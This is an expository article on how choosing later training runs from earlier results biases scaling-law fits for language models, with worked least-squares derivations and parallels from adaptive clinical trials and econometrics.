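# Bias in scaling-law fits when later training runs are chosen from earlier results

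## Scaling-law fits and how earlier results shape later runs

A scaling law is a formula that relates a machine-learning model's loss or test score to its training compute, number of parameters or amount of training data. For a language model, the loss is usually the average negative log-probability it assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text outside its training data, so lower is better. Researchers fit the formula to a set of small training runs and use it to predict the result of a run too expensive to try out. A series of runs of increasing size used this way is called a ladder.

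Researchers often use the results of their first few training runs to decide what to train next, when to stop and which runs to keep. Those early results then affect the fitted curve both as data and through the decisions based on them. The effect of those decisions can bias the prediction for a large model, even when the formula is right and every run went well. The statistics would be simple if researchers specified every run in advance and fitted the curve only after training them all.

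### The formulas

The simplest scaling law is a power law,

$$L = A\,C^{-\gamma},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), and $A$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln L = \ln A - \gamma \ln C,$$

a straight line with slope $-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.05$, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, or $\ln L$ by 0.115.

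Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that fitting a line to logarithms is very common. They generally advise against it because the logarithm changes the distribution of the errors and exaggerates errors at small values. Whether this harms the fit depends on the noise. If repeating a run changes its loss by about the same percentage at every model size, the noise is even on the log scale and a line through the logarithms is a sensible fit.

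A pure power law also implies that enough compute would bring the loss to zero, which cannot be right for text that is partly unpredictable. The most widely used alternative comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022 in their work on the language model Chinchilla:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the irreducible loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. ($A$ is a different constant from the one in the power law.) Training compute is roughly $C = 6ND$. For a fixed budget the best split between parameters and data satisfies $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, so the best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the lowest achievable loss is

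$$L = E + K\,C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

for some constant $K$. That is a power law again, with a floor under it.

In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters and estimated the best loss at each compute budget as $L = 1.030 + 60.894\,C^{-0.084}$. The constant term sets a floor of 1.030, which flattens the curve even on logarithmic axes. $\ln L$ falls by 0.125 per tenfold increase in compute at $10^{18}$ FLOP but by only 0.098 at $10^{21}$, so a straight line in logarithms is a local approximation. When the researchers held out their 1.7-billion-parameter model as a test, the Chinchilla fit had a typical error of 0.0174 in loss, against 0.0056 for a newer formula in which the effects of parameters and data interact.

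### Least squares on a short ladder

The running example is about as small as a ladder can be. Write $y$ for the natural logarithm of the loss, and $x$ for compute in decades (factors of ten) above the smallest run. Suppose for now that the straight line is exactly true, and that each run lands a little off it:

$$y_i = a + b x_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad b = -\gamma \ln 10.$$

The noise $\varepsilon_i$ is independent from run to run and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. For illustration, $\sigma = 0.005$, which is about half a percent of the loss. The first two runs are at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The lab wants to know the loss at a target scale of $x = 8$. If the smallest run takes $10^{18}$ FLOP, the target takes $10^{26}$.

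Least squares picks the line that minimises the sum of squared gaps between the data and the formula. Its slope is

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2},$$

with bars for averages over the runs, and the line passes through $(\bar x, \bar y)$. For what follows it helps to write the prediction at a target $x^*$ as a weighted sum of the results:

$$\hat y(x^*) = \sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^* - \bar x)(x_i - \bar x)}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}.$$

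With only two runs, the fitted line goes through both points, and the weights at $x^* = 8$ are $-7$ and $8$. The prediction error is $8\varepsilon_2 - 7\varepsilon_1$, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{113}\,\sigma \approx 10.6\sigma$, or 0.053, so half a percent of noise per run becomes about 5% in the predicted loss. A third run at $x = 2$, planned from the start, changes the weights to $-19/6$, $1/3$ and $23/6$ and reduces the standard deviation to about $5.0\sigma$, or 0.025.

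Real ladders have more runs and shorter extrapolations, but the same magnification is easy to find there. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared independent fits of a scaling law with an irreducible-loss term, each based on 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, where the estimate of irreducible loss dominates the prediction.

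The weights sum to 1 and $\sum_i w_i x_i = x^*$, so the prediction equals the truth plus $\sum_i w_i \varepsilon_i$. If the lab fixed all the run sizes beforehand, the weights are constants, so noise that averages zero still does after weighting, and the prediction is unbiased. Once an early result influences the size of a later run, the weights depend on the noise, and the weighted noise need not average zero. This is true even if each new run's noise averages zero given everything that came before it. In econometric terms, weak exogeneity holds but strict exogeneity fails.

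### Noise, bias and what counts as a repetition

Noise here means how much a run's result would change if the same run were repeated with another random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five seeds, and the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027. Hardly any of that variation came from the finite size of the test set. It was up to three times as large with higher learning rates or smaller batches. *LayerRoPE* (2026), a comparison of transformer designs, reports standard deviations of up to 0.016 across three seeds at 58 and 134 million parameters. At a loss of 3, standard deviations of 0.0027 and 0.016 correspond to about 0.001 and 0.005 in $\ln L$, so the example's $\sigma$ is towards the high end for losses.

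Benchmark scores can be much noisier than losses. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens differed widely in accuracy across eight seeds, and accuracy still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. A law for scores may therefore need a much larger $\sigma$ than a law for losses.

Many studies do not estimate $\sigma$. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) used one run per combination of model size and data, always with seed 42. Another seed would have given a different loss, and this variation cannot be measured from runs that all use the same seed. The study repeated its curve fitting with 30 seeds, but those affect only the search for the best curve through the same points.

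The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions of the whole study and the true value. Each repetition includes the decisions about which runs to train, and these can create bias even when the noise in every run averages zero. Suppose a lab trains a run at $x = 1$. If the loss looks disappointing, the lab trains a second run at the same size and averages the two, but if the loss looks good, it moves on. Averaging reduces the error from unusually high first losses but leaves the error from unusually low ones unchanged, so over many repetitions the lab's estimate of the loss at $x = 1$ is too low on average.

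Redrawing only the seeds while holding the number of runs fixed would not reveal this bias. The bias is defined over repetitions in which a different first result leads to whatever decision the lab would then have made. Common error bars leave out that step. For instance, Ajroldi and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their coefficients by drawing 1,000 samples with replacement from their training runs and refitting each time. This is a reasonable way to see how much the fit depends on particular runs, but every sample keeps the decisions that led to those runs. An interval computed this way can be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

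It also follows that a single finished ladder isn't enough to determine the bias, because chance can make an unbiased procedure miss by 3% or a badly biased one predict accurately. To calculate the bias, one has to know or assume the rule used to make decisions from the results.

### Five routes from earlier results into the fit

The rules affect a fit in very different ways. In the table, "recipe" means everything about a training run except its scale: the data mixture, the architecture, the optimiser, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate.

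| What earlier results decide | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the next run | A steep first slope tempts the lab into a bigger jump | Run sizes carry traces of earlier noise, and the fitted slope can miss the true one on average |
| Whether to stop | The lab ends the ladder once the loss meets a goal | Ladders tend to end on good luck, with no further runs to dilute it |
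| Which of several runs stays in the fit | The lab keeps the lowest loss among several seeds or settings | The surviving loss is too low on average |
| A better recipe for later runs | Small runs reveal a better data mixture, and only the large runs use it | The slope absorbs gains that did not come from compute |
| Which region of scale the runs sample, while the formula is only approximate | The lab adds runs around the best model size so far | The fit suits that region and can be wrong outside it |

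Using earlier results to choose run sizes or decide when to stop, or keeping only the best run, biases the fit because the results are noisy, so reducing the noise reduces the bias. Changing the training recipe between runs or fitting an approximate formula causes errors even if every run is perfectly repeatable.

One sensible tuning procedure can combine several of these. For *LayerRoPE*, the researchers tried eight learning rates at 60 million parameters, then four, three and two at 130, 250 and 500 million, centred on the previous best rate or on the trend so far. At 1 billion parameters they trained each design once, at the rate given by the trend. At every size in the sweep, they extended the range until the best rate was no longer at its edge. Earlier losses therefore helped set the learning rates for later runs, the results determined when the sweep stopped, and the comparison used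 the rate with the lowest loss. The number of rates compared also fell from eight to one as the models grew. Any downward bias from selecting the lowest loss is therefore likely to be largest for the smallest models, and bias that varies with model size in this way changes the slope of a fitted line.

Selecting the best runs can bias a scaling-law fit, but researchers also rely on this selection to find the law. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, using the best of 4, 16, 64 or 256 hyperparameter configurations at each scale. No law was visible with 4 configurations, and it was accurate only with 256. The lowest loss in a large search, which is the number published, is low partly because the settings are better and partly by chance. Ajroldi and colleagues had at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model size and data budget.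 They smoothed over the noise to locate the best settings, but they fitted the scaling law to the lowest raw losses, which still included the effect of chance.

Li and colleagues give nearly opposite advice, recommending a learning rate that is either fixed or set from model size by a formula. In their experiments, sweeping over learning rates made the fit less stable than using a fixed rate. They suspect that the sweep never included the true optimum, so each model missed it by a different amount. This is compatible with the results of Lourie and colleagues, whose laws did not appear in sweeps over only a handful of rates. Fixing the rate keeps the selection of lucky runs out of the fit, but it brings back a recipe problem because the same rate suits some model sizes better than others. Li and colleagues got very different laws when they used the best rate for their 1-billion-parameter models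 than when they used the best rate for their 12-million-parameter models.

The search for the best split between parameters and data at a given compute budget is a textbook case of earlier results determining the size of later runs. One can train a few models, see whether the larger or smaller ones have lower loss, and bisect towards the optimum, so each new model size depends on the previous losses. Li and colleagues mention this method and note that it quickly becomes too expensive, so researchers commonly interpolate between a fixed set of runs instead.

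The fit also depends on which ratios of training tokens to parameters the runs cover. Li and colleagues refitted existing data using either only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter or only runs with at least 22. Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the first fit put the optimal ratio below 18 and the second put it above 22, so each estimate fell on the same side as the runs used to produce it. A lab that guessed the best ratio and then sampled around it could easily confirm its guess.

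### What published studies record

It is hard to say how often these routes matter in the literature, because so much about the fits goes unreported. Of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, 45 quantify a scaling law. Only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, so at least 17 of the 45 do not. Analysis code is available for 19 papers, and metric scores or model checkpoints for 17. Most of the papers that give the number of data points per law used fewer than 50, and some used as few as 4. A majority report no meaningful validation of the law.

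Li and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for authors. Some of its questions relate indirectly to feedback from earlier results, such as how many models the authors trained and at which sizes, how they chose hyperparameters, and whether they used all the data points. According to the survey's tables, one group dropped its smallest models, another removed outliers, and Hoffmann and colleagues used the lowest-loss model at each compute budget. For 22 of the 51 papers, the tables list the subset of data used in the fit as "not specified".

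Neither the checklist nor the tables record whether the authors chose later runs after seeing earlier results. A ladder of ten sizes fixed in advance would get the same entries as one chosen a size at a time. The survey gives no evidence on whether most published laws come from adaptive designs, and a reader who has only the usual methods section generally cannot rule out an adaptive design.

Ajroldi and colleagues published all their runs, including those outperformed by a better setting, so that others can redo the selection and see how much the scaling law depends on it. To reconstruct how earlier results shaped later runs, a reader would also need the order of the runs and the results the researchers had at each decision.

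## Working out the bias when earlier results set the size of the next run

Least squares is unbiased if the run sizes are independent of the noise in the fitted runs, and generally biased if they depend on it. Sizes are independent of the noise if they are fixed in advance or chosen for unrelated reasons, such as the hardware available next month or the results of a pilot study that is left out of the fit. If a lab uses the loss of its second run to decide how large to make the third, the magnitude and even the sign of the bias depend on the lab's rule for choosing the size.

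### Why the average error need not be zero

Put the runs into a matrix $X$ with one row per run. For the straight-line law, row $i$ is $(1, x_i)$, and the coefficients are $\beta = (a, b)'$, where the prime means transpose. The data are $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, and the least-squares estimate is $\hat\beta = (X'X)^{-1}X'y$. Substituting the first into the second gives the error exactly:

$$\hat\beta - \beta = (X'X)^{-1}X'\varepsilon.$$

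Whether this averages zero depends on what the run sizes reveal about the noise. Strict exogeneity is the condition

$$E[\varepsilon_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_n] = 0 \quad \text{for every } i,$$

so that knowing all the sizes, including the later ones, says nothing about whether run $i$ was lucky. Then $(X'X)^{-1}X'$ can be treated as a constant, the noise behind it averages zero, and the estimate is unbiased. Weak exogeneity asks for less:

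$$E[\varepsilon_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_i] = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The condition includes only the sizes up to and including run $i$, so the noise in run $i$ can affect the sizes of later runs. Mikusheva and Sølvsten (2025), in *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity*, define strict and weak exogeneity the same way for economic time series, where they consider strict exogeneity rarely plausible. A ladder satisfies weak exogeneity as long as each new run has fresh noise, whatever the lab's reasons for choosing its size.

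In the running example, the first two runs are at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the lab chooses $x_3$ after seeing their results. The two entries of $X'\varepsilon$ are $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$ and $\varepsilon_2 + x_3\varepsilon_3$. Both average zero. The choice of $x_3$ affects only the term $x_3\varepsilon_3$, which averages zero because $\varepsilon_3$ averages zero at each value of $x_3$.

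The trouble is in the other factor,

$$X'X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 + x_3 \\ 1 + x_3 & 1 + x_3^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which contains $x_3$ and therefore depends on $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, $E[UV] = E[U]\,E[V] + \mathrm{Cov}(U,V)$. Weak exogeneity makes the first term zero by making $X'\varepsilon$ average zero. It leaves the covariance between $(X'X)^{-1}$ and $X'\varepsilon$ alone, and that covariance is the bias.

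In a long series with few coefficients, $X'X$ divided by the number of observations usually approaches a constant, and the covariance shrinks. This is the standard textbook reason for not worrying about the bias, but a ladder of three or even ten runs is too short to rely on it.

### The third run of the ladder

Let $\delta = \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$, so that the measured slope between the first two runs is $b + \delta$. Loss falls with compute, so the true slope $b$ is negative ($-0.115$ per decade if $\gamma = 0.05$), and a negative $\delta$ makes the measured slope steeper than $b$. Suppose the lab jumps to $x_3 = 4$ if the measured slope is steeper than $b$ and otherwise takes the next step, $x_3 = 2$. No lab knows $b$, but a lab would make the same choices if it compared the measured slope with an expectation from earlier work that happened to be right. The figures for this ladder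 follow from the example's assumptions, not from a published study.

The spread of the three sizes is

$$S = \sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(x_3^2 - x_3 + 1),$$

which is 2 for the short ladder and 8.67 for the long one. The slope error is $\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)\varepsilon_i$ divided by $S$. Writing $\mu$ for the average of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the numerator becomes

$$\frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{2x_3 - 1}{3}\,(\varepsilon_3 - \mu).$$

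For independent normal noise of equal size, $\mu$ is independent of $\delta$, and so of $x_3$. The terms in $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_3$ therefore average zero even after division by $S$, which leaves

$$E[\hat b] - b = E\!\left[\frac{\delta}{2S}\right].$$

Now $\delta$ is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. It averages $+1.13\sigma$ when it is positive and $-1.13\sigma$ when it is negative, and each happens half the time. So

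$$E[\hat b] - b = \frac12\cdot\frac{1.13\sigma}{2 \times 2} - \frac12\cdot\frac{1.13\sigma}{2 \times 8.67} \approx 0.11\sigma$$

per decade. The fitted slope is too flat on average: the lab sees too little improvement from compute. To get the error at the target, $x = 8$, multiply the slope error by $8 - \bar x$, which is 7 for the short ladder and 6.33 for the long one. The predicted log loss comes out $0.78\sigma$ too high on average. With $\sigma = 0.005$ that is 0.0039, or about 0.4% of the loss.

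The early slope is equally likely to be too steep or too flat, and by the same amount. The bias arises because a distant third run largely overrides the first two, while a nearby one leaves most of their error in place. The long ladders, which began with a slope that was too steep, end up only $0.41\sigma$ too low at the target, while the short ladders, which began too flat, end up $1.97\sigma$ too high. Strict exogeneity also fails here, since among ladders with $x_3 = 4$ the first run's noise averages $+0.56\sigma$ and the second's $-0.56\sigma$, although both average zero over all ladders.

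Under this rule, the prediction has a standard deviation of about $3.8\sigma$, so the bias of $0.78\sigma$ is about a fifth of the scatter and impossible to notice in a single ladder. It matters more when someone pools results. Averaging over many ladders built by the same rule shrinks the scatter but not the bias, and after about 23 ladders the two are equal. Uneven noise can also increase the bias. If the smallest run is twice as noisy as the second, the bias rises to $1.7\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is now the noise of the second run.

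### How the rule determines the sign

The bias reverses if the lab instead jumps ahead when the early slope looks disappointingly flat, perhaps to check whether the trend recovers. This dilutes the pessimistic errors and keeps the optimistic ones. The table gives the bias under this rule and some others. In every row, the lab goes to $x_3 = 2$ when the condition for jumping ahead isn't met, and "expected" refers to a prior expectation that is correct.

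| The lab jumps to $x_3 = 4$ if | Bias in slope, per decade | Bias in predicted log loss at $x = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| The early slope is steeper than expected | $+0.11\sigma$ | $+0.78\sigma$ |
| The early slope is flatter than expected | $-0.11\sigma$ | $-0.78\sigma$ |
| The two log losses are lower than expected on average | $-0.07\sigma$ | $-0.51\sigma$ |
| The second loss alone is lower than expected | $+0.03\sigma$ | $+0.19\sigma$ |
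| The early slope differs from expectation by more than a set amount, in either direction | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows both describe a lab that makes a big jump in scale after good results. In the first, the good result is a steep slope, and the final prediction is too pessimistic. In the third, it is a pair of low losses. If the losses of two small runs are both too low by chance, they make the fitted line too flat, and the big jump that follows corrects most of this. If both are too high, they make the line too steep, and the small step that follows corrects less. The final prediction is therefore too optimistic. To tell which way a lab's law is off, one has to know whether it scaled up faster because of a steep slope or because of low losses.

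The last row shows that feedback doesn't always cause bias. If the choice of the third run depends only on the size of $\delta$, equal positive and negative errors lead to the same run and cancel. This requires symmetric noise and a correct expectation, so it is useful as a limiting case but can't be relied on in general.

The threshold's position matters a great deal too. Let the lab jump when the early slope is steeper than $b + t$, so that $t$ is the distance between its threshold and the truth. The bias at the target is then

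$$0.78\,\sigma\, e^{-t^2/(4\sigma^2)}.$$

The bias falls to $0.29\sigma$ at $t = 2\sigma$ and $0.014\sigma$ at $t = 4\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.005$ and a true slope of $-0.115$, $t = 4\sigma$ corresponds to a threshold of $-0.095$ or $-0.135$. The harm comes from decisions close enough for noise in the early runs to determine them, not from decisions that would have been the same with almost any seeds.

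Hard thresholds are also the worst case in another respect. Suppose the lab adjusts the size gradually, $x_3 = 3 - 50\delta$, so that it goes half a decade further for every 0.01 by which the early slope exceeds expectations. Write $g(\delta) = (8 - \bar x)/(2S)$ for the factor that carries $\delta$ into the prediction. For small noise, $g$ is close to a straight line and

$$E[\delta\, g(\delta)] \approx g(0)\,E[\delta] + g'(0)\,E[\delta^2] = 2\sigma^2 g'(0),$$

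which is proportional to $\sigma^2$. With a threshold exactly at the true slope, $g$ has a step at zero and the bias is proportional to $\sigma$. Halving the noise from 0.005 to 0.0025 cuts the bias of the gradual rule from 0.0015 to 0.00035 and that of the threshold rule only from 0.0039 to 0.0020.

For other ladders the algebra quickly becomes tedious, and simulation is easier. One assumes a plausible true law and noise level, draws the noise for the first runs, applies the lab's rule to choose the next size, continues until the last run, fits the line and records the error at the target. The average error over many repetitions estimates the bias. With 10,000 repetitions of the three-run example, this estimate is accurate to about $0.04\sigma$, which is enough to detect a bias of $0.78\sigma$. Because cases near a threshold in the rule matter so much, it makes sense to try several true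 slopes on both sides of each threshold.

### Sample means that come out too low

The case in the first row of the table resembles a well-studied one. In an adaptive experiment that compares several options, such as treatments or versions of a web page, researchers often collect more data on whichever looks best so far. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that if the procedure meets two conditions, the observed average of every option is, in expectation, at or below its true value.

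Under the first condition, called Exploit, a procedure that would choose option $k$ at one average must also choose it at any higher average, if the number of observations of $k$ and the data on all other options stay the same. Under the second, independence of irrelevant options, the values observed from $k$ don't affect which other option the procedure chooses when it doesn't choose $k$. With only two options, the first condition is enough. The bias is zero only if the number of observations of an option doesn't depend on the values it has produced.

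The proof relies on the fact that an option with lucky early results is sampled more often, which pulls its average back towards the truth. The average of an option with unlucky early results stays low because few further observations are taken to correct it. The ladder is biased by the same mechanism, with a large $S$ playing the role of a large number of observations.

A three-draw example makes it concrete. Two options succeed with probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The experimenter tries each once, then gives the third trial to the one with the better record, and to option 1 if they are tied. Nie and colleagues give the biases of the observed success rates as

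$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\tfrac12\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

If both probabilities are one half, each bias is $-1/16$. Option 1 misses the third trial only if it fails and option 2 succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time, and its record then stays at zero. In the other three cases, a second trial moves its record halfway to one half on average, giving 0.25 in one case and 0.75 in two. The average over the four equally likely cases is 0.4375, which is $1/16$ below one half.

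In simulations with normally distributed outcomes, Nie and colleagues found that the bias depends on what they call consequential competition. The bias is large when a few unlucky values can change how often the procedure returns to an option, and small when the option is too far ahead or behind for them to do so. The exponential in the threshold formula describes the same effect for the ladder. The bias also depended on the procedure. Always picking the current leader left a lasting bias even in the best option, while a procedure that allowed for the uncertainty of each average soon found the best option, and the bias in that option went to zero. *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, a simulation study of clinical trials with two treatments, reports larger biases for deterministic allocation rules than for partly randomised ones.

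The theorem applies directly to a lab that repeats runs at one scale. It is stated for quantities where higher is better, and the sign of the bias flips for losses, so a lab that gives extra seeds to its most promising configurations will on average record losses that are too high. The lab described earlier instead repeated a run after a disappointing loss and averaged the two. This violates the Exploit condition and reverses the bias, and the lab's recorded loss is $0.20\sigma$ too low on average.

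The theorem covers only averages of repeated observations of the same quantity, so it does not apply to a fitted slope, which combines results from different scales with both positive and negative weights. The table shows that predictions from a ladder can err in either direction, so the paper's title should not be read as a prediction about scaling laws.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has two closer parallels to a ladder, because in both, the earlier results determine a quantity rather than a choice among options.

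One is meta-analysis, the pooling of several trials of the same treatment. Kulinskaya, Huggins and Dogo (2015), in *Sequential biases in accumulating evidence*, asked what happens when researchers use the result of one trial to decide whether to run another and how large to make it, and then pool the two. For the decision whether to run it they derive

$$E[\hat\theta] = \theta - (1 - \omega_1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(p, \hat\theta_1),$$

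where $\theta$ is the true effect, $\hat\theta_1$ the first estimate, $p$ the probability of a second trial given that estimate, and $\omega_1$ the weight of the first trial in the pooled result. The formula also covers the lab that repeats disappointing runs. There $\omega_1$ is one half, $p$ jumps from 0 to 1 as the loss becomes disappointing, and the covariance is $0.40\sigma$, which gives the $0.20\sigma$ above.

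The size of the second trial can bias the pooled estimate in a similar way. Researchers usually calculate how many patients they need to detect an effect of a given magnitude, and smaller effects need more patients. If they use a fixed magnitude chosen on clinical grounds, the pooled estimate is unbiased. But if they use the first trial's estimate, a high estimate leads to a small second trial, which barely lowers the pooled estimate. Kulinskaya and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times with a true effect of 0.2, taking the variances and the first trial's size from real trials of fluoride toothpastes. The average bias was 49.9% of the effect when the first trial's estimates determined the size of the second, and about 0.1% when the calculation used the true effect.

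The simulation's 49.9% bias shouldn't be applied to scaling laws, because the first trial's standard error was about 0.57, nearly three times the effect, whereas the noise in the ladder's early slope is about 6% of the slope. The simulation's bias was about 0.17 of that standard error. This is close to the ladder's fifth of a standard deviation, although the two biases are measured against different quantities.

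In the toothpaste example, the bias also depends heavily on what one conditions on. With a rule that ran the second trial only if the required size fell within certain limits, the pooled estimate was 20% too low on average over all simulations. It was 8% too high where the second trial went ahead and 34% too low where it didn't. Kulinskaya and colleagues argue that these conditional figures matter more in practice, because a reviewer reads the literature after the decisions have been made. A reader who knows the lab's rule and sees a third run at $x = 4$ is in the same position, so the relevant error is $-0.41\sigma$ rather than the overall $+0.78\sigma$, which describes the lab's procedure.

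The other parallel is dose-finding, where doctors choose the next patient's dose from earlier patients' reactions, usually to find the dose that causes a reaction in a given share of patients. It is the closest medical parallel to choosing the next run size, because doses lie on a scale and the aim is to learn a curve. *Bias induced by adaptive dose-finding designs* (Flournoy and Oron, 2019) derives an explicit formula for the bias in the observed reaction rates. The rates tend to be too high above the target dose and too low below it, so a curve drawn through them tends to be too steep around the target. The asymmetry described by Nie and colleagues would produce this pattern. If the first patients at a high dose happen to react, the doctors lower the dose and don't collect the data that would correct the high rate. Similarly, they move up from a low dose if the first patients there happen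 not to react, which leaves the low rate uncorrected.

These results all come from theory and simulation, where the true value is known. No one can repeat a real trial or a real ladder of training runs thousands of times. The results show that ordinary decision rules produce biases large enough to matter when the early data are noisy.

### Laws with more coefficients

The straight line has two coefficients, while the Chinchilla formula has five. More coefficients make feedback more harmful. Mikusheva and Sølvsten work out why for linear regressions on time series.

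Suppose a regression has $K$ explanatory variables and $T$ periods, and that the error in one period shifts only the first variable in the next, by $a\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$. In effect, least squares estimates that variable's coefficient by first removing whatever the other variables can explain. What remains of the variable in period $t$ is a mixture of its values in many periods, including $t+1$, and the value at $t+1$ contains $\varepsilon_t$. So the cleaned-up variable is correlated with the current error even though the original wasn't. The expected numerator of the estimation error is

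$$a\,\sigma^2 \sum_t M_{t,t-1},$$

where $M$ is the matrix that does the removing. The sum is roughly $-\hat\rho K$, with $\hat\rho$ the average correlation between successive values of the variables. Relative to the sample size, the bias therefore grows with $\hat\rho K/T$.

Mikusheva and Sølvsten estimated the size of this bias in practice by drawing regressions at random from 108 US economic indicators covering 200 quarters and simulating data with the same dependence and feedback. For the combination of coefficients most exposed to the feedback, the bias was about half a standard deviation with 25 variables and about one with 50. Most other combinations were hardly affected. In theory, the usual estimate of the noise variance is also too low, which makes the fit look better than it is, but this effect was minor in the simulations. Mikusheva and Sølvsten also propose a corrected estimator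 for this kind of feedback.

These examples had eight or four observations per coefficient. A five-coefficient law would have the same ratios with 40 or 20 runs, and many published laws use no more than that. Intermediate checkpoints improve the ratio less than they seem to, because all the checkpoints of a run share its seed. For the purposes of feedback, they are closer to one observation than to many. They can still improve predictions. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted the five-coefficient formula by least squares to model families with as few as three models, and found that using losses recorded during training as extra data points improved predictions substantially.

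Two features of ladders make them more exposed to the bias than the ratio alone suggests. First, labs usually train from small to large, so successive sizes are strongly correlated. Mikusheva and Sølvsten advise researchers to worry when the sum of the $M_{t,t-1}$, divided by the sample size, exceeds 5–10% in absolute value. For a straight line through ten evenly spaced sizes, trained in order, it is 16%. Their rule of thumb comes from much longer series, so this is a warning sign, not an estimate of the bias. Second, a prediction for a distant target depends mostly on the coefficients for scale, and run size is the variable that the feedback changes. The exposed combination of coefficients is therefore likely to be close to the prediction a lab wants, whereas for the economists it may be one that nobody cares about.

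In an earlier version of their paper, Mikusheva and Sølvsten (2024) repeated a simulation with 800 periods instead of 200, keeping the number of variables at the same fraction of the sample. The standard deviation halved. The bias stayed the same because the number of coefficients grew with the sample. By contrast, a scaling law keeps the same five coefficients however many runs there are, so extra runs should reduce the bias, and under the paper's assumptions it eventually becomes negligible.

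The Chinchilla formula is nonlinear, so the identity $(X'X)^{-1}X'\varepsilon$ holds for it only approximately, with the formula's derivatives with respect to its coefficients in place of $X$. Nonlinear least squares can also be biased in small samples even without feedback. For a particular five-coefficient ladder, simulating the lab's rule is therefore more trustworthy than extrapolating from the economic results.

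### Measured noise in place of the illustrative value

All the ladder's biases are multiples of $\sigma$, so their practical size depends on how much the loss varies between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute (2025)* reports one of the more careful measurements, from five runs per setting of models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two sources of variation were independent, varying both would have given about 0.0105. The paper's interpretation, following earlier work, is that a small disturbance from any source is enough to cause most of the variation. With only five runs, though, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so the three figures are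 too uncertain to distinguish.

Choshen and colleagues give a much larger figure. They note that in published results, the loss varies by up to 3.5% between random restarts of the same architecture, and suggest that about 4% is the smallest difference that can be measured reliably. The 3.5% figure is the top of a range collected from very different models, so it is better used as an upper limit than as a typical $\sigma$.

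The next table shows the bias for the three-run ladder under the first rule, using these values and two measurements already mentioned. Where the source gives the variation in units of loss, the conversion to $\ln L$ assumes a loss of 3. The last column shows the extra compute needed to lower the loss by as much as the bias raises the prediction, if $\gamma = 0.05$.

| Source of the noise level | $\sigma$ in $\ln L$ | Bias in prediction | Standard deviation of prediction | Equivalent extra compute |
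|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues, 50 million parameters | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 1.4% |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, 300 million parameters | 0.0027 | 0.0021 | 0.010 | 4.4% |
| *LayerRoPE*, highest value reported | 0.0053 | 0.0042 | 0.020 | 8.7% |
| Choshen and colleagues, upper limit | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.13 | 73% |

For the loss of a well-behaved model, this kind of feedback shifts the prediction by a few tenths of a percent at most, even though the target is eight orders of magnitude beyond the first run and seven beyond the second. A lab that adjusts run sizes in response to early losses therefore has little reason to worry about this feedback alone. In the last row the shift is larger, but the ordinary scatter is so large that the ladder would be of little use even without feedback. Benchmark scores are closer to this noisy case, as the eight-seed experiment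 in *Physics of Language Models* showed. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was relatively stable in the same experiment.

Seed noise is hard to measure for large models. *Signal and Noise (2025)*, a framework for judging language-model evaluations, describes repeating runs with different seeds as too expensive at large scale. It instead uses the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run. This variation leaves out any shift the seed causes in the whole run, so it can't replace $\sigma$ in these formulas.

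The largest run's noise matters least for this bias. In the derivation, $\varepsilon_3$ dropped out because nothing in the ladder depended on the third run's result. The same is true of the last run in a longer ladder, so only the runs that influenced a later decision contribute. These are the smaller runs, which a lab can more easily repeat with several seeds.

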